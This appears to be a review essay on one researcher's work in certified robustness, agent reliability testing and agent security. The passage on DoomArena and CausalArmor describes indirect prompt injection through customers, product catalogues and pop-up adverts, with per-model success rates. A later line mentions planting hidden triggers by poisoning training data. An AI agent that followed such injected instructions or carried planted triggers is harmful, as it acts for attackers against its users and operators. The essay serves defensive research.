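The gain of 14 points at the smallest ImageNet radius is large, and the method's certified accuracy at radius 1.0 was 54.3%. Carlini and colleagues claim the lead on ImageNet up to radius 2, but their table shows an earlier method slightly ahead at 1.5 and 2.0. That method's ordinary accuracy was lower, however, at about 50%, compared with 77% and 60% for the diffusion method at those radii. Large radii require heavy noise, and Carlini and colleagues suspect that the denoiser then adds features of the wrong class.

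Some of the improvement comes from better classifiers rather than the denoiser. The CIFAR-10 classifier in the table had learned from a much larger collection of photographs. A classifier trained on CIFAR-10 alone reached 55.7% at radius 0.5. The best CIFAR-10 results also required fine-tuning on denoised images, which raised the CIFAR-10-only classifier to 63.8% and the stronger one to 65.5%.

### Improvements in 2025 and 2026

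Later researchers have mostly worked on the denoiser's mistakes and on the choice of σ. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) search for noise that misleads the classifier after denoising, then fine-tune the classifier on the resulting images. On ImageNet they report 74% certified accuracy at radius 0.5 and 29% at 3.0, compared with 68% and 22% when the fine-tuning uses random noise. They certified only 100 images, so each figure has a standard error of more than four percentage points.

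A single σ does not suit all images, because some tolerate much more noise than others. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, therefore train a second network to choose σ for each image. They smooth this network too, since an attacker might try to manipulate its choice, and certify only the smaller of the two radii. The extra step adds about 60% to the running time. On ImageNet, their method scored 48.0% at radius 1.0, against 41.0% for the leading rival that also varies σ. At radius 2.0 it scored 17.0%, against the rival's 25.2%. In the same table, a fixed σ of 0.5 did better than their method at every radius up to 1.5, and a fixed σ of 1.0 did better at 2.0. Choosing σ for each image helps a user who cares about small and large radii at once, but someone with a particular radius in mind could just pick a suitable fixed σ.

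Dvijotham returned to the subject at ServiceNow as third author of *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues, 2025). The method steers the diffusion model towards the original image over many steps, and uses the mathematics of data privacy to track how much the whole sequence reveals about that image. In a test on 250 ImageNet images, it classified 46.8% correctly with a certified radius above zero at σ = 1.5, compared with 38.4% for the 2022 method, but the 2022 method was slightly ahead at σ = 1.0. Another multi-step method had already reached 45.6% at σ = 1.5, so most of the gain was not new.

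### The small-norm objection

One objection to all these results is that the perturbations are too small to matter. Cohen and colleagues note that an ℓ2 radius of 1.0 allows an attacker to change one pixel by 255 brightness steps, or 1,000 pixels by 8, while a 224 by 224 image has about 50,000 pixels. An attacker can also put a sticker on the object, rotate it or photograph it in bad light, and each of these changes the pixels by far more than any certified radius. A certificate also only guarantees that the answer stays the same, not that it is correct. A classifier that confidently mislabels an image can have a large certified radius for the wrong label, and certified accuracy excludes such cases only because the test images come with correct labels.

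I think the usual reply, that researchers can certify larger radii as methods improve, is weak. Shpilevskiy and colleagues acknowledge that smoothing still handles only small attacks and lowers accuracy on legitimate images. Even a much larger ℓ2 radius would describe rotations poorly, because a rotation changes nearly every pixel without changing what the object is.

A better reply is to choose a different set of perturbations. In *TSS*, Li, Weber and colleagues (2020) add noise to quantities such as the angle of rotation instead of to the pixels. They certified 30.4% accuracy on ImageNet against every rotation of up to 30 degrees in either direction. Certificates therefore need not be limited to small-norm perturbations, though a guarantee about rotations does not cover stickers.

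A certificate protects against every attack within its set, including ones nobody has invented yet, apart from a small chance of sampling error. That is valuable if the set matches something an attacker can really do. For most image classifiers it doesn't, so the results are better evidence about how far guarantees can scale than about whether a particular product is safe.

### Prediction sets, deferral and private training

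Conformal prediction guarantees that a classifier's set of possible labels contains the true one at a rate the user chooses. Suppose the target is 90% and the user has 999 labelled examples that were not used in training. The user scores how badly the classifier's output fits each true label, sorts the scores, and takes the 900th smallest as a threshold. For a new input, the set contains every label whose score is no higher than the threshold. The guarantee holds only on average, and only if the new input comes from the same source as the 999 examples, so coverage for a rare disease could be much lower than 90%. The sets can also be too large to be useful. Stutz, Dvijotham and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Optimal Conformal Classifiers*, therefore simulate the procedure on small batches during training and train the network to produce smaller sets. *RRISE* now uses conformal calibration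 to speed up smoothing, with a network that predicts the result of the vote so that the vote doesn't have to be run.

CoDoC decides whether to accept a medical AI system's reading of a scan or defer to a clinician. Dvijotham was the lead author of the CoDoC study, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2023. CoDoC learns from past cases, using the AI system's confidence score, the clinician's opinion and the true diagnosis, to find the range of scores in which the clinician is more likely to be right. The team tested it on historical records. In a British breast-screening programme, where two readers examine each scan and a further opinion settles disagreements, it would have reduced false positives by 25% without missing more cancers, and cut the clinicians' workload by 66%. For tuberculosis, it reduced false positives by 5–15% with three of five commercial AI systems. A similar system for liver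 disease, described in *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist*, reduced the need for a radiologist's assessment by 74–92%. CoDoC offers no formal guarantee for any patient. Its benefit depends on future patients, clinicians and confidence scores resembling past ones, and tests on historical records cannot show how clinicians would behave if they knew they were seeing only the hard cases.

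Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn about one person from a trained model. It requires that adding or removing that person's data barely change the probability of any training outcome. The standard training method limits each example's influence and adds fresh, independent noise at every step, which reduces accuracy. Choquette-Choo, Pillutla and colleagues, including Dvijotham, studied noise that is correlated across steps, so that later noise can partly cancel earlier noise, in *Correlated Noise Provably Beats Independent Noise for Differentially Private Learning* (2023). They derived precise formulas for its effect on linear regression and proved when it beats independent noise. In their experiments on deep networks, it matched or outperformed earlier methods. The privacy guarantee holds wherever the data came from, as long as the software limits each example's influence and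 draws the noise correctly. The proof of better accuracy covers only linear regression and other convex problems, which do not include training deep networks.

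## Testing agents for rare failures and attacks, and specifying what they should do

A certificate for a classifier covers one answer at a time. An agent may take hundreds of actions, and each one changes the situation the agent faces next, so proving anything about a whole task is much harder. Dvijotham's work on agents relies mostly on tests and on checks that run outside the agent's neural network.

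### Finding rare failures

In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) show why random testing is too slow. They give the example of a carmaker that decides one crash outweighs 100 million miles of faultless driving. To be reasonably confident that its car crashes less than once in that distance, the company would have to test-drive it for at least 100 million miles. Dvijotham was the seventh of nine authors.

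They instead concentrated the tests on the starting conditions most likely to cause a failure, and tried this in two simulations. In one, a car drives round a randomly generated track and fails if it hits a wall, and the starting condition is the shape of the track. In the other, a humanoid tries to stay on its feet, and the starting condition is its initial pose.

Dangerous starts are hard to identify because a typical fully trained humanoid agent fell only about once in 110,000 episodes, which left almost no failures to learn from. Earlier versions of the same agent had fallen far more often, so Uesato and colleagues used the records from training to fit a predictor f(x), which estimates the probability that the agent will fail from start x. To find a failure, they drew 1,000 random tracks or 10,000 random poses, ran the agent from the one with the highest f, and repeated this until the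 agent failed.

Testing dangerous starts more often would inflate the estimate of the overall failure rate, so the estimator corrects for it. It draws a random start x, keeps it with probability √f(x), and gives each failure a weight proportional to 1/√f(x). Averaged over many repetitions, the estimate equals the true failure rate even if f is inaccurate, as long as f is never zero at a start where the agent can fail.

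For example, suppose 1% of starts lead to failure one time in 100 and the rest never do. Random testing needs about 10,000 episodes to find each failure. If the predictor identifies the dangerous 1% and every test uses one of those starts, finding each failure takes about 100 episodes. Multiplying the observed rate of 1 in 100 by the 1% share of dangerous starts gives the true overall rate, 1 in 10,000.

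The reduction in testing was larger in the experiments. The table gives the median amount of testing, across five agents, needed to find one failure, and the number of episodes needed to estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three with 95% confidence.

| Episodes needed | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| To find a failure, random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| To find a failure, targeted testing | 5 | 33 |
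| Median saving | 198-fold | 3,100-fold |
| To estimate the rate, random testing | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| To estimate the rate, targeted testing | 750 | 15,000 |

Random testing took 77 hours on average to find a humanoid failure. The targeted search took six minutes, after 70 minutes spent preparing the predictor. Uesato and colleagues also compared 50 versions of the humanoid agent saved at different points in training. Under random testing, 36 of them never failed, so it could not rank those versions. Targeted testing identified a version more than three times as reliable as the one random testing would have chosen. Reliability did not improve steadily during training, so taking the latest version would have been a poor choice.

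### Do weaker agents fail in the same way?

This method assumes that the earlier, weaker agents fail in ways related to the final one. Uesato and colleagues give an example in which the failure probability is a product, g(x) × h(agent), where g measures how hard the start is and h measures how fragile the agent is. In that case, g can be learned quickly from weak agents. An error in h does no harm, because it scales the estimated failure probability of every start equally and leaves their order unchanged. The researchers concede that the method is insufficient if the final agent's failures look nothing like the earlier ones.

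Suppose the example also had a second 1% of starts that fail one time in 100, but the predictor assigns them the same low risk as the harmless ones. The true failure rate is now 2 in 10,000. If f is 0.01 for the known dangerous starts and 0.000001 for everything else, only about one test in 200 uses a start from the missed group, and a failure there turns up about once in 20,000 tests. The estimate is still correct on average, but a team that runs 1,000 tests has a 95% chance of seeing no such failure, and its estimate will then be about half the true rate. In the remaining 5% of cases, a single heavily weighted failure pushes the estimate to about ten times the true rate.

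The experiments are good evidence that nothing like this happened in the two simulations. Uesato and colleagues checked their estimates against rates measured by brute force, over 5 million driving episodes and 20 million humanoid ones, and missing a large group of failures would have made the estimates erratic. A team testing a real car could not make this check, since the point of the method is to avoid driving that far. Both simulations also had one simple kind of failure, and the weaker agents came from the same training run as the final one. A failure that requires a skill the earlier versions lacked would not appear in their records. Running random tests in parallel, as Uesato and colleagues suggest, ensures that the method is never more than twice as slow as random testing, but it can't reveal failures that random testing would also miss.

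### Correcting an unsafe action

A robot or a cooling system can do damage while it is still learning, so Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, added a safety layer that checks each action and, if necessary, corrects it before the agent carries it out. A model learned from logged data predicts the next value of a safety measurement as c + g·a, where c is the current reading, a is the action and g is the measurement's sensitivity to it. If the prediction exceeds the limit, the layer makes the smallest change to the action that brings the prediction back to the limit. Suppose the temperature is 28 degrees, the limit is 30, and each unit of action adds 2 degrees. An action of 3 would bring the temperature to 34, so the layer reduces the action to 1. Dalal and colleagues report no violations during training in their simulations. The formula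 assumes that only one limit requires a correction at a time and that the agent can avoid danger by adjusting its next step or two. If the learned model's prediction is wrong, the layer could let an unsafe action through.

### DoomArena

Language-model agents may also face attackers who try to make them fail. An attacker can hide instructions in the web pages, emails or database entries that an agent reads, which security researchers call indirect prompt injection. *DoomArena* (Boisvert, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a framework that Dvijotham helped build at ServiceNow for testing agents against such attacks.

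DoomArena plugs into existing test environments, including τ-bench, which simulates customer service, and BrowserGym, which tests agents on websites. A wrapper around the environment inserts malicious content while the agent works. A short configuration file sets the threat model by specifying which component the attacker controls, which attack to use and what counts as success. A tester can switch from a dishonest customer to a tampered product catalogue by changing a few lines, and reuse one attack in several environments.

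The table shows how often attacks succeeded against two agents with no added defence.

| Setting and what the attacker controls | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Airline service, the customer | 29.3% | 2.7% |
| Online shop, the product catalogue | 34.8% | 39.1% |
| Online shop, both | 70.8% | 39.5% |
| Discussion site, a banner advert | 80.7% | 60.5% |
| Discussion site, a pop-up advert | 97.4% | 88.5% |

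Claude was much safer than GPT-4o against dishonest customers but slightly less safe against a tampered catalogue, a difference that matters to a buyer and that a single security score would have hidden. Boisvert and colleagues say that attacks often reinforce each other. In the shop, they did so against GPT-4o, but combining them barely changed Claude's figure. This comparison is loose because the combined figures count only the trials in which both attacks ran. On tasks that involve operating a whole computer, Boisvert and colleagues report that pop-ups succeeded 78.6% of the time against GPT-4o and 22.9% against the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

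LlamaGuard, a small model that screens text for unsafe content, caught none of the customer-service attacks. GPT-4o worked better as a judge of incoming content. When GPT-4o was also the agent, the judge cut the success rate of the catalogue attack from 34.8% to 8.7%, and that of the combined attack from 70.8% to 28.2%. On the discussion site, the judge stopped every attack, but the agents completed none of their tasks while under attack, because they abandon a task as soon as the judge flags something. An attacker who only wants to stop the agent from working would still succeed. Even without an attacker, the judge reduced GPT-4o's success rate on ordinary airline tasks from 47.3% to 33.3%.

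### CausalArmor

A newer model, Gemini 3 Pro, was no safer by default. In a DoomArena test where the attacker could read the conversation and adapt to it, Kim and colleagues found that attacks on the model succeeded 88.9% of the time. Their defence, CausalArmor, reduced this to 3.65%. Success on ordinary tasks fell only from 73.6% to 71.0%, though the agent took 38% longer. A trained filter called PiGuard let 5.6% of attacks succeed but lowered success on ordinary tasks to 55.1%.

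CausalArmor intervenes only when the agent proposes a risky action, such as sending a message or changing a file. It measures the influence of each piece of text X in the agent's context C on the proposed action Y:

influence of X = log P(Y given C) − log P(Y given C without X)

A smaller model calculates these probabilities, and CausalArmor divides the result by the length of Y. In normal use, the user's request has the most influence. If a web page or a tool's output has more influence than the request, another model removes the suspicious instructions from that text. CausalArmor also blanks out the agent's later reasoning, which may already reflect the attacker's goal, and the agent chooses again.

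Kim and colleagues prove that the chance of a successful attack is at most T × N × e^−(β+γ), where T is the number of steps and N is the number of malicious actions available. The number β measures how strongly the agent prefers the right action when it sees no untrusted text, and γ measures how far the cleaned text still favours the right action over a malicious one. With 20 steps and 10 malicious actions, the bound is 6.7% if β + γ = 8, but if β + γ = 5 it exceeds 100% and so guarantees nothing. The proof requires β to hold at every step and for every malicious action. Kim and colleagues support this assumption with the agents' high success rate on ordinary tasks, but that rate is an average and cannot establish a worst case. They also warn that attackers could spread their influence over several pieces of text, and advise against using CausalArmor as the only defence.

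*Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025), another of Dvijotham's security papers, showed that attackers can plant hidden triggers in agents by poisoning the data or models used to train them.

### Better benchmarks and larger proofs

MATS describes three themes in Dvijotham's current programme. The first is testing agents in realistic conditions and fixing the bugs in existing security benchmarks. The second is combining and scaling up provable defences, particularly randomized smoothing and networks with Lipschitz constraints. The third is a "science of specification", motivated by the view that researchers have put far more effort into aligning agents than into specifying how they should behave.

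Part of the case for better benchmarks comes from a paper Dvijotham co-supervised. Bhagwatkar and colleagues used a language model as a simple filter between an agent and its tools, removing suspicious instructions from everything the tools returned. On AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark, the filter cut the success rate of attacks against GPT-4o from 57.7% to zero. They concluded that the benchmarks' attacks were too weak, since such a simple defence could defeat them. On another benchmark, Agent Security Bench, 16.3% of attacks still appeared to succeed. The researchers attributed this to the scoring, which counts any use of certain tools as a successful attack even when the tool does something harmless. They proposed fixes and a tougher test procedure, in which an attacking model that knows about the defence keeps revising its attack.

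Their criticism also weakens the evidence for VeriGuard, a defence that Dvijotham co-authored in the same month. *VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) reports that no attack in Agent Security Bench succeeded against the defence. But asking a language model whether each action broke the policy also reduced attack success to zero. VeriGuard's measured advantage over this check was that agents completed more of their tasks (63.3% against 40.2%, both using Gemini 2.5 Flash).

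### A science of specification

VeriGuard starts from a request in ordinary language, such as a rule that an agent may not email anyone outside the company. A language model turns the request into a short program that allows or blocks actions, along with formal conditions that the program must satisfy. A conventional software verifier then either proves that the program meets the conditions or returns a counterexample, which the language model uses to fix the program. The proof is feasible because the program is tiny compared with a neural network. VeriGuard did best where the rules were clear-cut, and it made no errors in a test of who may see which hospital records.

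The proof covers only the program. A language model wrote the conditions, and Miculicich and colleagues acknowledge that the user must check them by hand. Another language model extracts the facts that the program needs, such as the recipient's address, from the agent's proposed action. In their step-by-step comparison, attack success had already fallen to zero before they added the formal proof, so the proof brought no measurable gain in security on this benchmark. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) argues that language models have made it practical to translate instructions into formal rules automatically. Somebody still has to confirm that the translation is right.

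Many rules also depend on facts that nobody knows for certain. Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, with Dvijotham as last author, address this by computing an upper limit on the probability that an action breaks a policy. In their example, an agent redacts file A, merges the result with file B and prepares to send it to an outside company. File A is sensitive with probability 0.9, file B with probability 0.2, and the redaction tool fails with probability 0.1. If these events are independent, the chance of a leak is

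0.9 × 0.1 + 0.2 − (0.9 × 0.1 × 0.2) = 0.272

But they may not be independent. In the worst case, the tool fails only when A is sensitive and B is not, which gives 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. A monitor that blocks any action with a risk of 30% or more would allow this one under the independence assumption but block it under the worst-case assumption.

The computation needed to find the exact worst case grows exponentially with the number of facts. Solko-Breslin and colleagues therefore use a semidefinite relaxation to compute an upper limit on the worst case, as Dvijotham had done earlier for neural networks.

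The guarantee relies on the strong assumption that an attacker cannot change how often the tools fail. But an attacker who controls a document could word it so that a detector misses the sensitive parts. Solko-Breslin and colleagues suggest using detectors only on trusted inputs, or training them to resist such wording. Provable defences could limit how far an attacker can influence a detector, but existing certificates for text cover only narrow changes, such as replacing words with synonyms from a list.

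### Hatfield-Dodds's objections

In his 2024 talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds criticised three common arguments for using formal verification to make AI safe. The talk was not aimed at Dvijotham. He maintains Hypothesis, a popular tool that tests software by searching for inputs that break a stated property. He supports verification as one method among several and objects mainly to exaggerated claims for it.

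He argues that a model's weights are "completely intractable to reason about", since even a few billion parameters are far more than verification tools can usefully handle. He adds that proofs are irrelevant to the real program if they treat a computer's rounded numbers as exact. Dvijotham concedes much of this in his programme, which lists scale as an open problem. The claim about size is no longer quite right, because image classifiers with two billion parameters now have Lipschitz certificates, though those networks were designed to be certified.

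A better answer is to leave the model's weights alone and check what the agent is about to do, as VeriGuard and the probabilistic monitor do. The size of the model then doesn't matter. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, several universities and other companies, also argues that developers should treat the model as an untrusted component and enforce security rules around it. Such rules can block forbidden actions, but they cannot ensure that the agent chooses well among the permitted ones.

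Hatfield-Dodds also criticises the proposal to have AI write formally verified software as a substitute for building generally capable AI. He likes the software but doubts that it could compete with machine learning at what machine learning does best. He also points out that a simple loop turns a tool into an agent. This criticism does not apply to Dvijotham, whose programme aims to secure agents rather than replace them. VeriGuard uses AI-written, verified code as a safeguard around an agent, which is compatible with Hatfield-Dodds's view.

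Some researchers propose proving that an AI system is safe according to a formal model of its surroundings. His most serious objection is that somebody must then show that the model is accurate, so he says of the problem that "you've just moved it around a bit". His most extreme example is a proposal to require proof that the products of DNA synthesis machines are safe for humans, which would take biology that nobody yet knows. He would rather people spent the time on threat modelling, which means asking directly what could go wrong and why.

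Dvijotham's programme allows for much of this. DoomArena begins with a threat model, and the specification theme includes finding out what cannot be formally specified. His recent papers also concern much more modest properties. A rule against sending sensitive files to outsiders requires no theory of human biology, but it does require reliable information about which files are sensitive and where they went, which a better proof cannot supply. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), a study that replayed recorded attacks through formal monitors, similarly concluded that the value of monitoring depends as much on what the record of an agent's actions contains as on what the rule language can express. For example, if the record omits which file an agent read, no rule about sensitive files can catch the leak.
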